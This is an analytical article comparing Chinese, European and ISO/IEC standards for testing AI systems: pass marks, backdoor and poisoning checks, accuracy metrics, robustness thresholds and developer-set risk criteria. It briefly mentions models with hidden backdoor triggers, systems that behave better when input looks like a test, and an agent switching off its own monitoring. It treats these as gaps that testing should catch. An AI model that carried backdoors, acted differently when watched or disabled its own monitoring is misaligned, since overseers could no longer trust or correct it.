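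The 90 per cent pass mark is binding, but the list of 31 risks that defines a safe answer is in another informative appendix, as is the method for measuring the score. On a strict reading, a developer could write 100 easy questions, score 95 per cent and claim conformity. Officials deciding on a filing would be unlikely to accept that claim, but a developer that doesn't have to file, or a foreign company that adopts the standard voluntarily, could make it more easily.

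The requirement for backdoors is weaker than either of those pass marks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when a particular word or pattern appears in its input. Developers must test for backdoors regularly, but they choose the detection method and decide what counts as a finding. Under the appendix, testers check that the developer has a detection plan and has kept records, so a developer with a poor detector that never finds anything would pass. A pass mark would be difficult to write, though, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model has no backdoors.

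The requirements for accuracy and reliability are looser still and cover only the developer's process. The developer must take measures to make answers fit the user's intention, agree with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and contain more useful content. Testers check the technical plan for these measures, but they don't have to ask the model any factual questions, except through the 40 questions for sensitive services. Similarly, for attacks through a model's input, such as injection attacks, the developer has to monitor and keep logs but doesn't have to show what share of attacks it stops.

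All the tests of the model's behaviour also consist of questions and answers. They do not show what a model does as an agent with access to other software, which separate draft standards cover.

### How the 2024 version differed

How binding the numbers are has changed twice. The first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, February 2024), was a technical document without the status of a national standard. The question banks were in chapter 8 and the pass marks in chapter 9, both in the main text, and the list of 31 risks was normative. Every pass mark was a "shall" requirement, including those for refusals. The requirements for the question bank were weaker, because it "shall" be comprehensive but only "should" have 2,000 questions, and the document stated that missing a "should" did not affect the overall result.

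The draft national standard of May 2024 then moved all the pass marks for answers and refusals, including the 90 per cent mark, to an appendix "for reference". The final text moved only the 90 per cent mark back into the body. The standard gives no reason. Perhaps the drafters wanted one firm number that officials could cite and preferred to keep the others easy to adjust.

The 2025 standard also loosened or dropped other requirements from TC260's 2024 document. The earlier document told providers to suspend users who entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider choose the number. The 2024 document also required companies that build on somebody else's model to use one that had been through filing, and to assess the supply chain of their chips. It required three responsible people, including the company's legal representative,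 to sign an in-house assessment. The 2025 standard drops these requirements, along with a sentence about deception and biological or chemical weapons.

The earlier document was also more forgiving in how it assessed compliance. A provider could use a different measure from the prescribed one if it explained the measure and proved that it worked equally well. A provider that failed some clauses received the verdict "partially met" and had to describe its plan for meeting them. The 2025 appendix has only two results for each item, compliant or non-compliant, and no overall verdict, so officials must decide how many failures to allow.

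The final standard adds a regular search for backdoors and rules for models that run on a user's own device. It also requires the question banks to cover every language and type of output. This matters because a model that is safe in Chinese may be less safe in English. But the minimum is still 2,000 questions in total. If a service produces text and images in two languages, a bank of the minimum size has an average of 500 questions for each combination of language and output type, to cover up to 31 risks.

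### Companion standards on data

Two other recommended standards took effect on the same day, 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652 covers the data for pre-training, in which a model acquires general knowledge, and for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt it to particular tasks. This standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), is formally stricter than GB/T 45654 on one point. It puts the 96 and 98 per cent marks in a numbered chapter of the main text, and data that misses them is non-compliant. A developer that claims to follow both standards therefore can't treat the marks as only a reference. However, the sample checked by hand is smaller, at 4,000 items from all the training data together, while GB/T 45654 specifies 4,000 for each type.

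GB/T 45652 also requires each source to supply at least 1 per cent of its type of data, which limits each type to 100 sources. No large collection of web text could comply if each website counted as a source, so developers presumably group websites together, but the standard doesn't explain how. The rule is probably meant to stop developers from claiming diversity by adding a few token files.

Some checks that alignment researchers would look for first are only recommended, and are optional in the assessment. Developers "should" test their data for poisoning, in which an attacker plants material that makes the model worse in general or wrong on chosen inputs. They "should" also run a "value alignment" check on fine-tuning data to find and deal with items that conflict with human values or ethics. This second check covers only the data and does not test the trained model's values or behavior.

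GB/T 45674 covers annotation, the work of people who label data or write sample answers for training. It separates functional annotation, which teaches the model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely. One of its examples is a question about how to build a perpetual motion machine. The good answer explains that the laws of thermodynamics rule it out, and the bad one gives a design process and wishes the user success.

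The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) recommends that safety items make up at least 3 per cent of all annotated data, with at least 200 for each risk. The 2024 draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, recommended 30 per cent of fine-tuning annotations. The two figures have different bases, but the cut is still steep. The 2025 standard requires the organiser to discard a batch if more than 5 per cent of its safety items fail the quality check. At least one reviewer must approve each safety item, and nobody may review their own work.

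### Labels on the output

GB/T 45654 leaves the labelling of images and videos to other rules, mainly the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025. Regulators released that standard and an accompanying regulation on 14 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025). The internet regulator issued the regulation with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting authority, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

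The labelling standard's numerical requirements are easy to check. Lettering on an image or video must be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a video 1,080 pixels high. A video must show the label for at least two seconds at the start. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". The newsletter Geopolitechs's translation, in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, uses "should" for all of these, although the standard is mandatory.

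Files also need a hidden label in their metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. The label records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, who produced it, and a unique number for the item. The standard permits digital watermarks inside the content but doesn't require them, so a screenshot of a labelled picture can end up with no hidden label.

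## Europe's standards and thresholds set by the developer

Under JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, developers decide how much risk is acceptable and then test their systems against their own criteria. The draft sets no figure comparable to the 90 per cent pass mark for a model's answers in TC260's main standard.

TC260 was writing standards for services that generate content for the public, while the European Commission asked JTC 21 for standards that would suit every high-risk system under the AI Act, including software that marks exams, screens job applicants or helps doctors read scans.

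### The Commission's request and the drafts so far

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten areas. It requires the standards to include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and "implementable methods to assess compliance", but only "where applicable", which gives the committee a lot of discretion. The request sets no pass marks and specifies only "an appropriate level" of accuracy.

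The decision's deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the Commission adopted it and a year earlier than the date in the JTC 21 secretariat's slides. The Commission had reason to expect a delay, since Kroet (2025) had reported in April, in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, that CEN-CENELEC thought the work would probably run into 2026.

A draft European standard has the prefix "prEN" and a finished one "EN". A draft normally goes to an enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, then back to the committee for changes, and finally to a formal vote. Luxembourg's standards body listed the committee's main drafts in July 2026, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). With later catalogue entries added, the programme looks like this:

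| Area in the request | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | At enquiry since May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Under development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry since 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |
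| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4, with prEN 18281 on computer vision | Part 4 began as a project in August 2026 |
| Robustness | Formerly in prEN 18229-2, with accuracy | No separate part in the July list |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | At enquiry since 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development |

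The cybersecurity draft reached enquiry more than eight months late, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the logging draft more than fifteen months late, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Unless the Commission extends its request, which expires on 28 February 2027, some of the drafts may still be unfinished by then.

The numbering of the 18229 series is confusing because the committee keeps dividing it. JTC 21 first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" for five of the ten areas, from logging to robustness, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. By late 2025 the framework had a second part, on accuracy and robustness. Part 2 now covers transparency, and accuracy has moved to Part 4. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards institute DIN,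 still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract is about transparency.

This has already caused an error in another draft. The risk management draft's only normative reference is to a Part 1 on "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the Part 1 now at enquiry covers only logging. The committee can easily correct the reference before publication.

### EN 18286, the first standard with legal effect

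The Commission has cited one of these standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, in the Official Journal. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

The standard's status was easy to misread over the summer. CEN's catalogue entry recorded the end of the approval vote on 11 June but still labelled the standard "Not Published" and "Not Harmonized". Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July. BSI, the British standards body, launched its own edition on 23 July, and its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) already credited the standard with "providing presumption of conformity". This was almost twelve weeks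 too early, because only citation has that effect. By contrast, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) described citation as expected "later in 2026".

EN 18286 is a management system standard. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system. In the introduction to the October 2025 draft, "quality" means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has clauses on responsibilities, staff competence, data management, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. One clause covers verification and validation.

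*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the result as "governance, documentation, lifecycle and evidentiary controls". These are process requirements on the four-level scale. A developer of hiring software can use EN 18286 to show that it has a procedure for validating the software, but the standard does not limit how often the software may reject a qualified applicant. The natural place to look for that limit is the risk management standard.

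### From a hazard to a pass mark

CEN's members sell the full text of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A free sample contains the scope, most of the definitions and the clause headings. The headings show the order of work, and many of the duties behind them come from Article 9 of the AI Act, which the draft supports. An example with an invented CV-screening system and figures illustrates how a developer might work through all the steps.

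The developer begins with the system's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. This system ranks applicants for office jobs, and recruiters read only the CVs at the top of the list. A recruiter might also use it for warehouse jobs, which the developer never tested it for. The draft's definitions cover both intentional and unintentional foreseeable misuse.

Next, the developer identifies hazards and works out how each could hurt someone. The hazard here is the training data, which consists of past hiring decisions by managers who tended to turn down people with career gaps. The system may learn to mark applicants down for such gaps. A qualified applicant who spent two years caring for a child could then rank lower and lose an interview, which may be unlawful discrimination.

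The draft treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose the developer's customers receive 2,000 applications a year from qualified people with career gaps. In a first trial, the system rejects 30 per cent of these applicants, compared with 20 per cent of equally qualified people without gaps. The difference of 10 percentage points means about 200 people a year lose an interview because of their career gaps. The developer rates the severity as high because a job matters a great deal and the applicants will probably never learn why they were rejected.

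The developer then needs a criterion for acceptable risk, and decides that the two rejection rates may differ by no more than 3 percentage points, or about 60 people a year. The draft covers these criteria in clause 4, before hazards and testing, and Article 9 requires developers to define their metrics and thresholds in advance. This makes it harder to declare a disappointing result good enough. But the draft's advice on the evidence for such criteria is in Annex D, a single page of informative text.

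For the test plan, the developer has recruiters pick 2,000 CVs from qualified people, half with career gaps and half without. It runs them through the version it intends to sell and compares the two groups' rejection rates. The first version fails by 7 points.

The developer now has to reduce the risk. Article 9 puts changes to the design first, then other safeguards, and then information and training for the people who use the system. The developer removes employment dates from the CVs, retrains the system and tests it on a fresh set. The rejection rates are now 22 and 20 per cent, so the system passes. The residual risk is about 40 lost interviews a year, which the developer must judge together with the other risks, such as poor results for applicants writing in a second language. After the system goes on sale, the developer collects information from customers and checks whether its estimates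 were right.

The developer chooses the sample size as well as the limit, and even a strict limit can be weak if the sample is small. With 1,000 CVs in each group, a system with a true difference of 4 points would show a difference of 3 or less about 30 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the true difference is below 3 points when the test measures 2, the developer would need about 9,000 CVs in each group, which is four and a half years' worth of qualified applicants with career gaps.

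A competitor could set the limit at 12 points and sell the first version unchanged, because that version accepted 70 per cent of qualified people with career gaps and 80 per cent of those without, a difference of 10 points. The competitor could also cite the four-fifths rule, a well-known American benchmark under which regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The first version's ratio is 87.5 per cent, which is above that threshold.

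Both companies would have identified a hazard, set a measurable criterion, tested against it and kept records. An auditor who checked only whether they had followed the steps would pass them both. The draft therefore falls slightly short of an ordinary test requirement, because each developer uses its own hazard analysis to decide even which properties to test.

The draft also defines testing broadly. It takes its definition from an international software testing standard, in which a "test item" can be a software component, a whole system, a requirements document or a user guide. Reading a manual for mistakes can therefore count as a test. But Article 9 still requires developers to test the high-risk system itself before it goes on the market.

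### Should the developer set the number?

According to its scope section, the draft requires developers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has the same sentence about manufacturers. The AI draft also takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971 and its definition of risk management from a guide for writers of medical device standards.

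In this product-safety tradition, the manufacturer knows its device best and must justify its decisions in a file that others can inspect. This lets a general standard cover both thermometers and pacemakers, even though a fault that would be a nuisance in a thermometer could kill someone with a pacemaker.

The argument applies well to AI. An error rate of 5 per cent might be excellent for software that sorts applications for later human review, but terrible for software that decides who gets emergency care. Fundamental rights are even harder to quantify, and an informative annex to the draft discusses how their protection varies. If JTC 21 set one figure for all high-risk systems, that figure would have to be either so lenient that the most dangerous systems could meet it or so strict that it kept useful and fairly harmless ones off the market. Developers would also have an incentive to stop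 improving their systems once they reached it.

The developer gains from a lenient criterion, while other people bear the risk. Europe has copied the flexibility of the medical device standard but not much of the outside review that makes it tolerable. An outside body reviews the manufacturer's work for all but the least risky medical devices. The AI Act lets developers of hiring software assess their own systems, so the software may go on sale before anyone outside the company sees the limit of 12 points.

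A market surveillance authority can still argue that a threshold is not "appropriate to the intended purpose", as Article 9 requires. But once the Commission cites the standard, the presumption of conformity makes that argument harder to win. A similar conflict arose with ISO 14971. An annex to its 2012 European edition explained that manufacturers were not free to choose their own threshold and stop there, because European law required them to reduce all risks as far as possible. Article 9 likewise requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design. If a cheap fix would bring the difference in rejection rates from 12 points to 2, a developer that stopped at 12 could break the law even if it met its own criterion.

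Medical standards also offer a better approach than a single number for everything. ISO 14971 doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, but more specific standards set some limits. For example, ISO 15197 requires at least 95 per cent of a home blood glucose meter's readings to be within 15 per cent of the laboratory value when glucose is at or above 100 milligrams per decilitre. The manufacturer still manages the other risks under ISO 14971, but it can't choose a looser accuracy limit and claim to meet ISO 15197.

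The Commission's request lets JTC 21 write such standards for particular sectors and uses. The main projects on Luxembourg's July list include two on computer vision but none on hiring, credit scoring or exams. For those uses, no specific standard supplements the open-ended criterion in prEN 18228. This seems a more serious weakness than the lack of a number in the general standard.

### What counts as the state of the art

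The AI Act requires developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". prEN 18228 defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note, this means accepted good practice and "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". The definition is much more conservative than the everyday sense of the phrase, which suggests the newest and best technology available. The committee had little choice, because the wording closely follows the Commission's request.

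There are good reasons for this caution. An experimental test may give different results in different laboratories, or fail a safe system because of an undiscovered flaw in the test. Developers also need to know what an authority will expect before they spend years building a product. If every new paper could change the legal standard, a small company would need its own researchers to keep track of the changes.

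Under this definition, the newest tests are the easiest to leave out, and in AI they may be the only tests for a newly discovered weakness. Suppose researchers show that a certain kind of system behaves better when its input looks like a test, and propose a way to detect this. The definition doesn't prohibit using the method, but as long as the method counts as experimental, a developer under commercial pressure can reasonably argue that the state of the art does not include it, and skip the test. The definition also doesn't specify who decides when a method has matured.

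Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the committee's work closely, says one cause of delay is that the regulator is asking for standards "where there is no existing state of the art". Where that is the case, the committee has to either invent a practice and standardise it at the same time, or write a requirement general enough to fit whatever practice emerges.

### Accuracy, robustness, data, bias and cybersecurity

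Under the request, accuracy means a system's capability to perform the task for which its developer designed it, and should not be confused with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. For example, if 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and the CV-screening system rejects everyone, it is right about 950 people and has a statistical accuracy of 95 per cent, but it is useless to the employer.

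Developers will have to select and declare accuracy metrics and "reliably measure and validate" the results. They choose the metrics and the levels themselves, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the requirement sets no pass mark. The request also requires JTC 21 to establish metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain kinds of systems "where justified", which is the committee's clearest opportunity to set numerical thresholds.

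Part 4 of the trustworthiness framework is unlikely to set thresholds. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the document will contain concepts, requirements and guidance and is "not specific to any particular sector". Its abstract mentions no metric. The draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, is more specialised and, judging by its title, covers evaluation methods. But a method for measuring how often a system misses a pedestrian does not set an acceptable rate of misses.

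For robustness, the request refers the committee to Article 15(4) of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from people or other systems. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. Developers of systems that keep learning after sale must also address feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its future training data. Neither the request nor the Act prescribes a robustness test or metric. A developer of a system that ranks CVs could add spelling mistakes to them and measure how many rankings change, but would have to decide for itself how many mistakes to add and how much change to accept.

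The standards for data must cover Article 10 of the Act, which requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Unlike China's data standard, Article 10 sets no sample size or error rate, but it covers some things that the Chinese sampling test doesn't, such as whether the data fit the place and people the developer intends the system for.

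Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect people's safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. It doesn't name a bias metric. The obvious place for one is prEN 18283, whose title includes "concepts, measures and requirements". The choice of metric could decide whether a system passes. The first version of the CV-screening system failed on the difference in rejection rates but passed on the ratio of acceptance rates, though both are reasonable ways to describe the same 2,000 decisions.

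The cybersecurity draft covers more concrete threats. Its abstract, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, repeats much of Article 15(5) of the Act. Developers need measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool the model, attacks that extract confidential information, and flaws in the model. Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* confirms that the draft contains both requirements and controls for such threats.

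The abstract also mentions "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions, which would go further than only requiring a security procedure. But neither description specifies a required attack, a number of attempts or a maximum success rate for attacks. Without these, two developers could both report testing for poisoned data even if one had tried a single known attack and the other had paid specialists to spend a month inventing new ones.

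Checking the details costs money, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the cybersecurity draft from €149.80. The German public enquiry closed on 15 July. Finished standards may become easier to get. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. In its request, the Commission acknowledges that people may apply for access to them, but it doesn't extend this to drafts, which people need to read if they want to change the text.

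### The 2025 decision to hurry

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved special measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group, drawn from experts already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The normal working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

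The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote and go straight to publication if the enquiry vote is positive. The committee then addresses the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it is supposed to start immediately.

CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several members of the committee objected that a smaller drafting group and fewer stages would weaken consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. The drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and members were already struggling to agree on them. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would still see the drafts, and that the enquiry remained open to all national members.

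Both sides have a point about participation, but postponing the comments seems harder to defend. Suppose an expert shows during the enquiry that a bias test misses a common form of discrimination, and most countries vote yes anyway. The committee could publish the test unchanged and promise to fix it later. If the Commission then cited that version, authorities would have to argue against a standard with a documented weakness. The Commission might catch the problem when it reviews the standard before citing it, but it checks the text against the Act and may not repeat the technical debate.

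In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more transparency in how the EU's AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The case for speed is also weaker than it was in October 2025, when the Act's high-risk duties were less than a year away. The EU has since postponed them, partly because the standards were late, according to the second recital of *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, the Commission could cite a standard adopted in late August 2027 just before the duties for hiring and credit scoring begin that December. Developers would then have almost no time to adapt, so the committee can't use all of the extra time, but it probably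 has enough to answer serious technical objections before publication.

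## ISO/IEC test methods for accuracy, robustness, bias and red teaming

JTC 21 can borrow some of the tests European developers will need from SC 42, the international committee. The two have already worked together on a standard for testing neural networks. But SC 42 publishes both management system standards and test methods under similar-looking numbers, and a customer who asks a supplier for an "ISO certificate" for AI will usually get one that covers the supplier's management system.

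### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 has to write an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It also has to carry out internal audits and management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company explains in a "statement of applicability" which of them it uses and why it leaves out the others. ISO does not issue certificates itself. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they do what the documents describe. The auditor normally returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers what these auditors need to know.

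ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on verification and validation that requires a company to define and document how it checks its AI system and by what criteria, but the standard sets no minimum level of performance. For example, a company might sell software that sorts patients' messages to a hospital into appointment requests, routine questions and urgent problems. It could decide that recognising a quarter of the urgent messages is good enough, run a test and file the result. The auditor would then find a plan, a criterion and a record. A sceptical auditor might ask how the company squared that criterion with its assessment of the effects on patients, but would be questioning the company's reasoning without having tested the software.

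The certificate may also cover only one department or product line, and the company can release several new versions of its model between annual visits. A certificate still has some value to the hospital, because a company that keeps records and has named a responsible person will find it harder to lose or ignore a bad test result. But the hospital has to ask for the result separately.

### From a risk to a test

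*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) is SC 42's general guide to testing. A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, but ISO uses the format for subjects still too unsettled for a full international standard. SC 42 wrote the guide with SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, because it applies SC 7's software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. ISO/IEC's catalogue lists it at 34 pages and 159 Swiss francs. Developers also need the 29119 parts on test processes and test documentation, which are among its normative references.

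The 29119 series works for any software, but AI is harder to test because its behaviour depends on training data as well as code, and the tester may have no correct answer to check an output against. A tester can look up or calculate the right result for a payroll program, for example, but nobody has written down the correct category for every message a patient might send. TS 42119-2 therefore adds specialist tests for data and models to the ordinary tests for components and whole systems.

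The developer starts with the risks. For the hospital software, the worst is probably that an urgent message ends up in the routine pile. The developer then chooses tests to fit that risk:

- For the data, two nurses could label the same messages independently, and the developer could count how often they disagree. The specification's definition of "ground truth" comes with a warning that labels don't always match reality. A model can agree perfectly with its labels and still be wrong about the patients.
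- For the model, the developer could measure how many urgent messages it recognises, then repeat the test with spelling mistakes. It should also plan later tests for "concept drift", in which the input data change over time and the model gets worse. Messages during a flu epidemic may look quite different from the ones in the training set.
- For the system, the developer could send a message through the hospital's real inbox and check that a nurse gets an alert. A perfect model is useless if the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads.

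The developer next picks a technique for designing test cases and a coverage measure, which shows what share of the possibilities the cases cover. It might divide messages by topic, length and language, and count how many combinations it has tried. Finally, it documents the plan, the cases and the results along the lines of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, so that others can see what it tested and repeat the tests.

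The scope of TS 42119-2 covers choosing and applying tests, but includes no result that a system must reach. Its example of a risk assessment is in an informative annex. Part 3 of the series, on verification and validation, also covers formal methods and simulation, and ANSI's web store has a final draft of it from 2026. Part 3 provides guidance on processes, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark.

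### Accuracy, and an unhelpful 86 per cent

For software that sorts things into categories, SC 42 has a more detailed method, ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it without changes as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). An informative annex contains a worked example for a model with three classes, labelled A, B and C. The table uses the annex's numbers but replaces the letters with the hospital's categories.

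| Software's answer | Really an appointment request | Really routine | Really urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment request | 400 | 150 | 14 |
| Routine | 23 | 3,800 | 144 |
| Urgent | 13 | 355 | 65 |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers. Here it is 4,265 out of 4,964, or 85.9 per cent, which sounds respectable. But the software recognised only 65 of the 223 urgent messages. This share, 29 per cent, is the "recall" for the urgent class. The "precision" is worse, since only 65 of the 433 messages that the software marked as urgent really were, or 15 per cent. The F1 score combines the two:

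F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true positives (65), FP the number of false alarms (368) and FN the number of misses (158). The result is 130 / 656, or 19.8 per cent.

Like the CV-screening system that rejected everyone, a program that called every message routine would look accurate. It would score 86.7 per cent, slightly better than the model. The specification recommends, but does not require, considering such trivial baselines and not using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced.

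There are also several ways to average over the classes. A plain average of the three F1 scores is 63.9 per cent, while an average weighted by class size is 87.6 per cent. The annex also includes a "macro" accuracy of 90.6 per cent, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A supplier could advertise any of these figures. The specification requires the supplier to report why it chose one kind of average, but doesn't forbid choosing the one that makes the system look better.

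Most of its binding rules are about running a fair experiment. Anyone comparing models has to use the same test data for all of them, keep those data out of the training set, and keep the hardware and system software unchanged during the assessment. Developers also must not use information from the test set to adjust a model's settings, a rule that TC260's main standard does not have.

Test scores can be inflated even when no file is in both the training and the test set. The specification gives the example of a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. If the two sets contain different recordings of the same person, the model can recognise the person instead of the accent and score far better than it would with strangers. The developer has still met the requirement (a "shall") because the recordings don't overlap, and only a recommendation (a "should") covers this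 kind of leak.

Another problem is trying many comparisons and reporting the best. If a developer runs m independent significance tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, or 64 per cent for 20 tests. The specification explains two corrections. It recommends that evaluators report which significance tests they used, or state that they used none.

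One annex contains a table of accuracy scores on the ImageNet image collection, from 63.3 per cent for AlexNet to 84.4 per cent for EfficientNet-B7. These are old benchmark results, and the annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC is drafting a replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, which would be a full international standard and cover more kinds of system. SC 42 registered the draft for its enquiry vote on 29 May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

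### Robustness by proof and by sampling

A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods. The second, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), covers mathematical proof and is the standard that SC 42 developed with JTC 21.

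One property that developers can try to prove is stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes within a stated range. In symbols:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D(x)

Here f is the network, x is an input such as a photograph, and D(x) is the set of altered versions of x that shouldn't make a difference to the output. In the standard's example, a network has correctly labelled a picture as a car, and the developer wants it to give the same label for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. An attempt to prove that it does can end with a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

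A proof can cover far more cases than developers could test one by one. In a colour picture of a car that is only 100 by 100 pixels, there are about 168 billion ways to change a single pixel. A proof can cover all of them, but it usually applies only to that picture, so another picture of a car needs its own proof. Developers can sometimes prove a property for all valid inputs if each input has a clear meaning, like the distances and speeds in an aircraft's collision avoidance system.

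The methods are also hard to apply to large networks. The standard describes self-attention layers as the hardest part of verifying transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Part 2 therefore suits a small network in an aircraft or a medical device much better than a large language model. Stability alone also doesn't show that a network works, because a network that labelled every picture "car" would be stable.

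The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), covers statistical tests and is still a draft. Its simplest measure is the drop in performance:

drop = performance in normal conditions − performance in altered conditions

Suppose an improved version of the hospital software recognises 90 per cent of urgent messages in clean text and 84 per cent when the text has spelling mistakes, a drop of 6 percentage points. Under the draft, the developer has to set a threshold before the assessment, and the system "shall be considered robust along that property" if the drop is smaller than that threshold. This software would count as robust with a threshold of 10 points but not with one of 5, and almost any system would count as robust with a threshold of 40. The word "shall" makes this conclusion mandatory, although it depends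 on a threshold the developer chose.

A poor system can also score well on this measure. Software that recognised 50 per cent of urgent messages in clean text and 48 per cent in text with spelling mistakes would drop by only 2 points. A hospital would need to set a minimum for performance on clean text too.

The draft also allows a more direct test, in which the developer changes each message slightly and counts how often the answer changes when it shouldn't. If 30 answers out of 1,000 change, the failure rate is 3 per cent. Nobody needs to know the correct category of any message, because the test only compares two answers from the same software. The measured failure rate is compared with a threshold that the developer again sets in advance, and the draft doesn't set a minimum number of test items. If the true rate is 5 per cent and the threshold is 3 per cent, the software has a 28 per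 cent chance of passing with 50 messages, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance with 1,000.

The draft is stricter about procedure. Developers have to justify their thresholds in writing, test different disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, and repeat the assessment regularly with the same thresholds once the system is in use. They are normally expected to set thresholds at the planning stage, but a developer that hasn't done so can set them later, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". It may therefore already know roughly how the system performs when it chooses the threshold.

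The draft has only two sentences on measuring adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool the network. Testers can count misclassifications when changes to the input are kept within a set limit, and can use well-known attack methods to make the changes. The draft doesn't specify the limit or require any particular attack. Its list of attack methods includes "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques", which are mainly ways of studying how a network works inside, so this passage could use another edit.

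Both Part 2 and the draft Part 3 include reachability, a property more relevant to AI agents. It concerns whether an agent, acting over many steps, can get into a state that the developer wants it to avoid, such as a collision between two aircraft. The forbidden state could in principle be that the agent has switched off its own monitoring. However, the draft warns that sampling can miss some of the sequences that lead to the forbidden state, and it recommends the statistical method only if the range of outputs is small enough. A language model that can write any command has far too large a range of outputs to meet that condition. SC 42 covers controllability in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200.

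The enquiry vote on Part 3 has closed, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue, so the committee may still change these clauses in response to comments.

### Bias depends on the comparison

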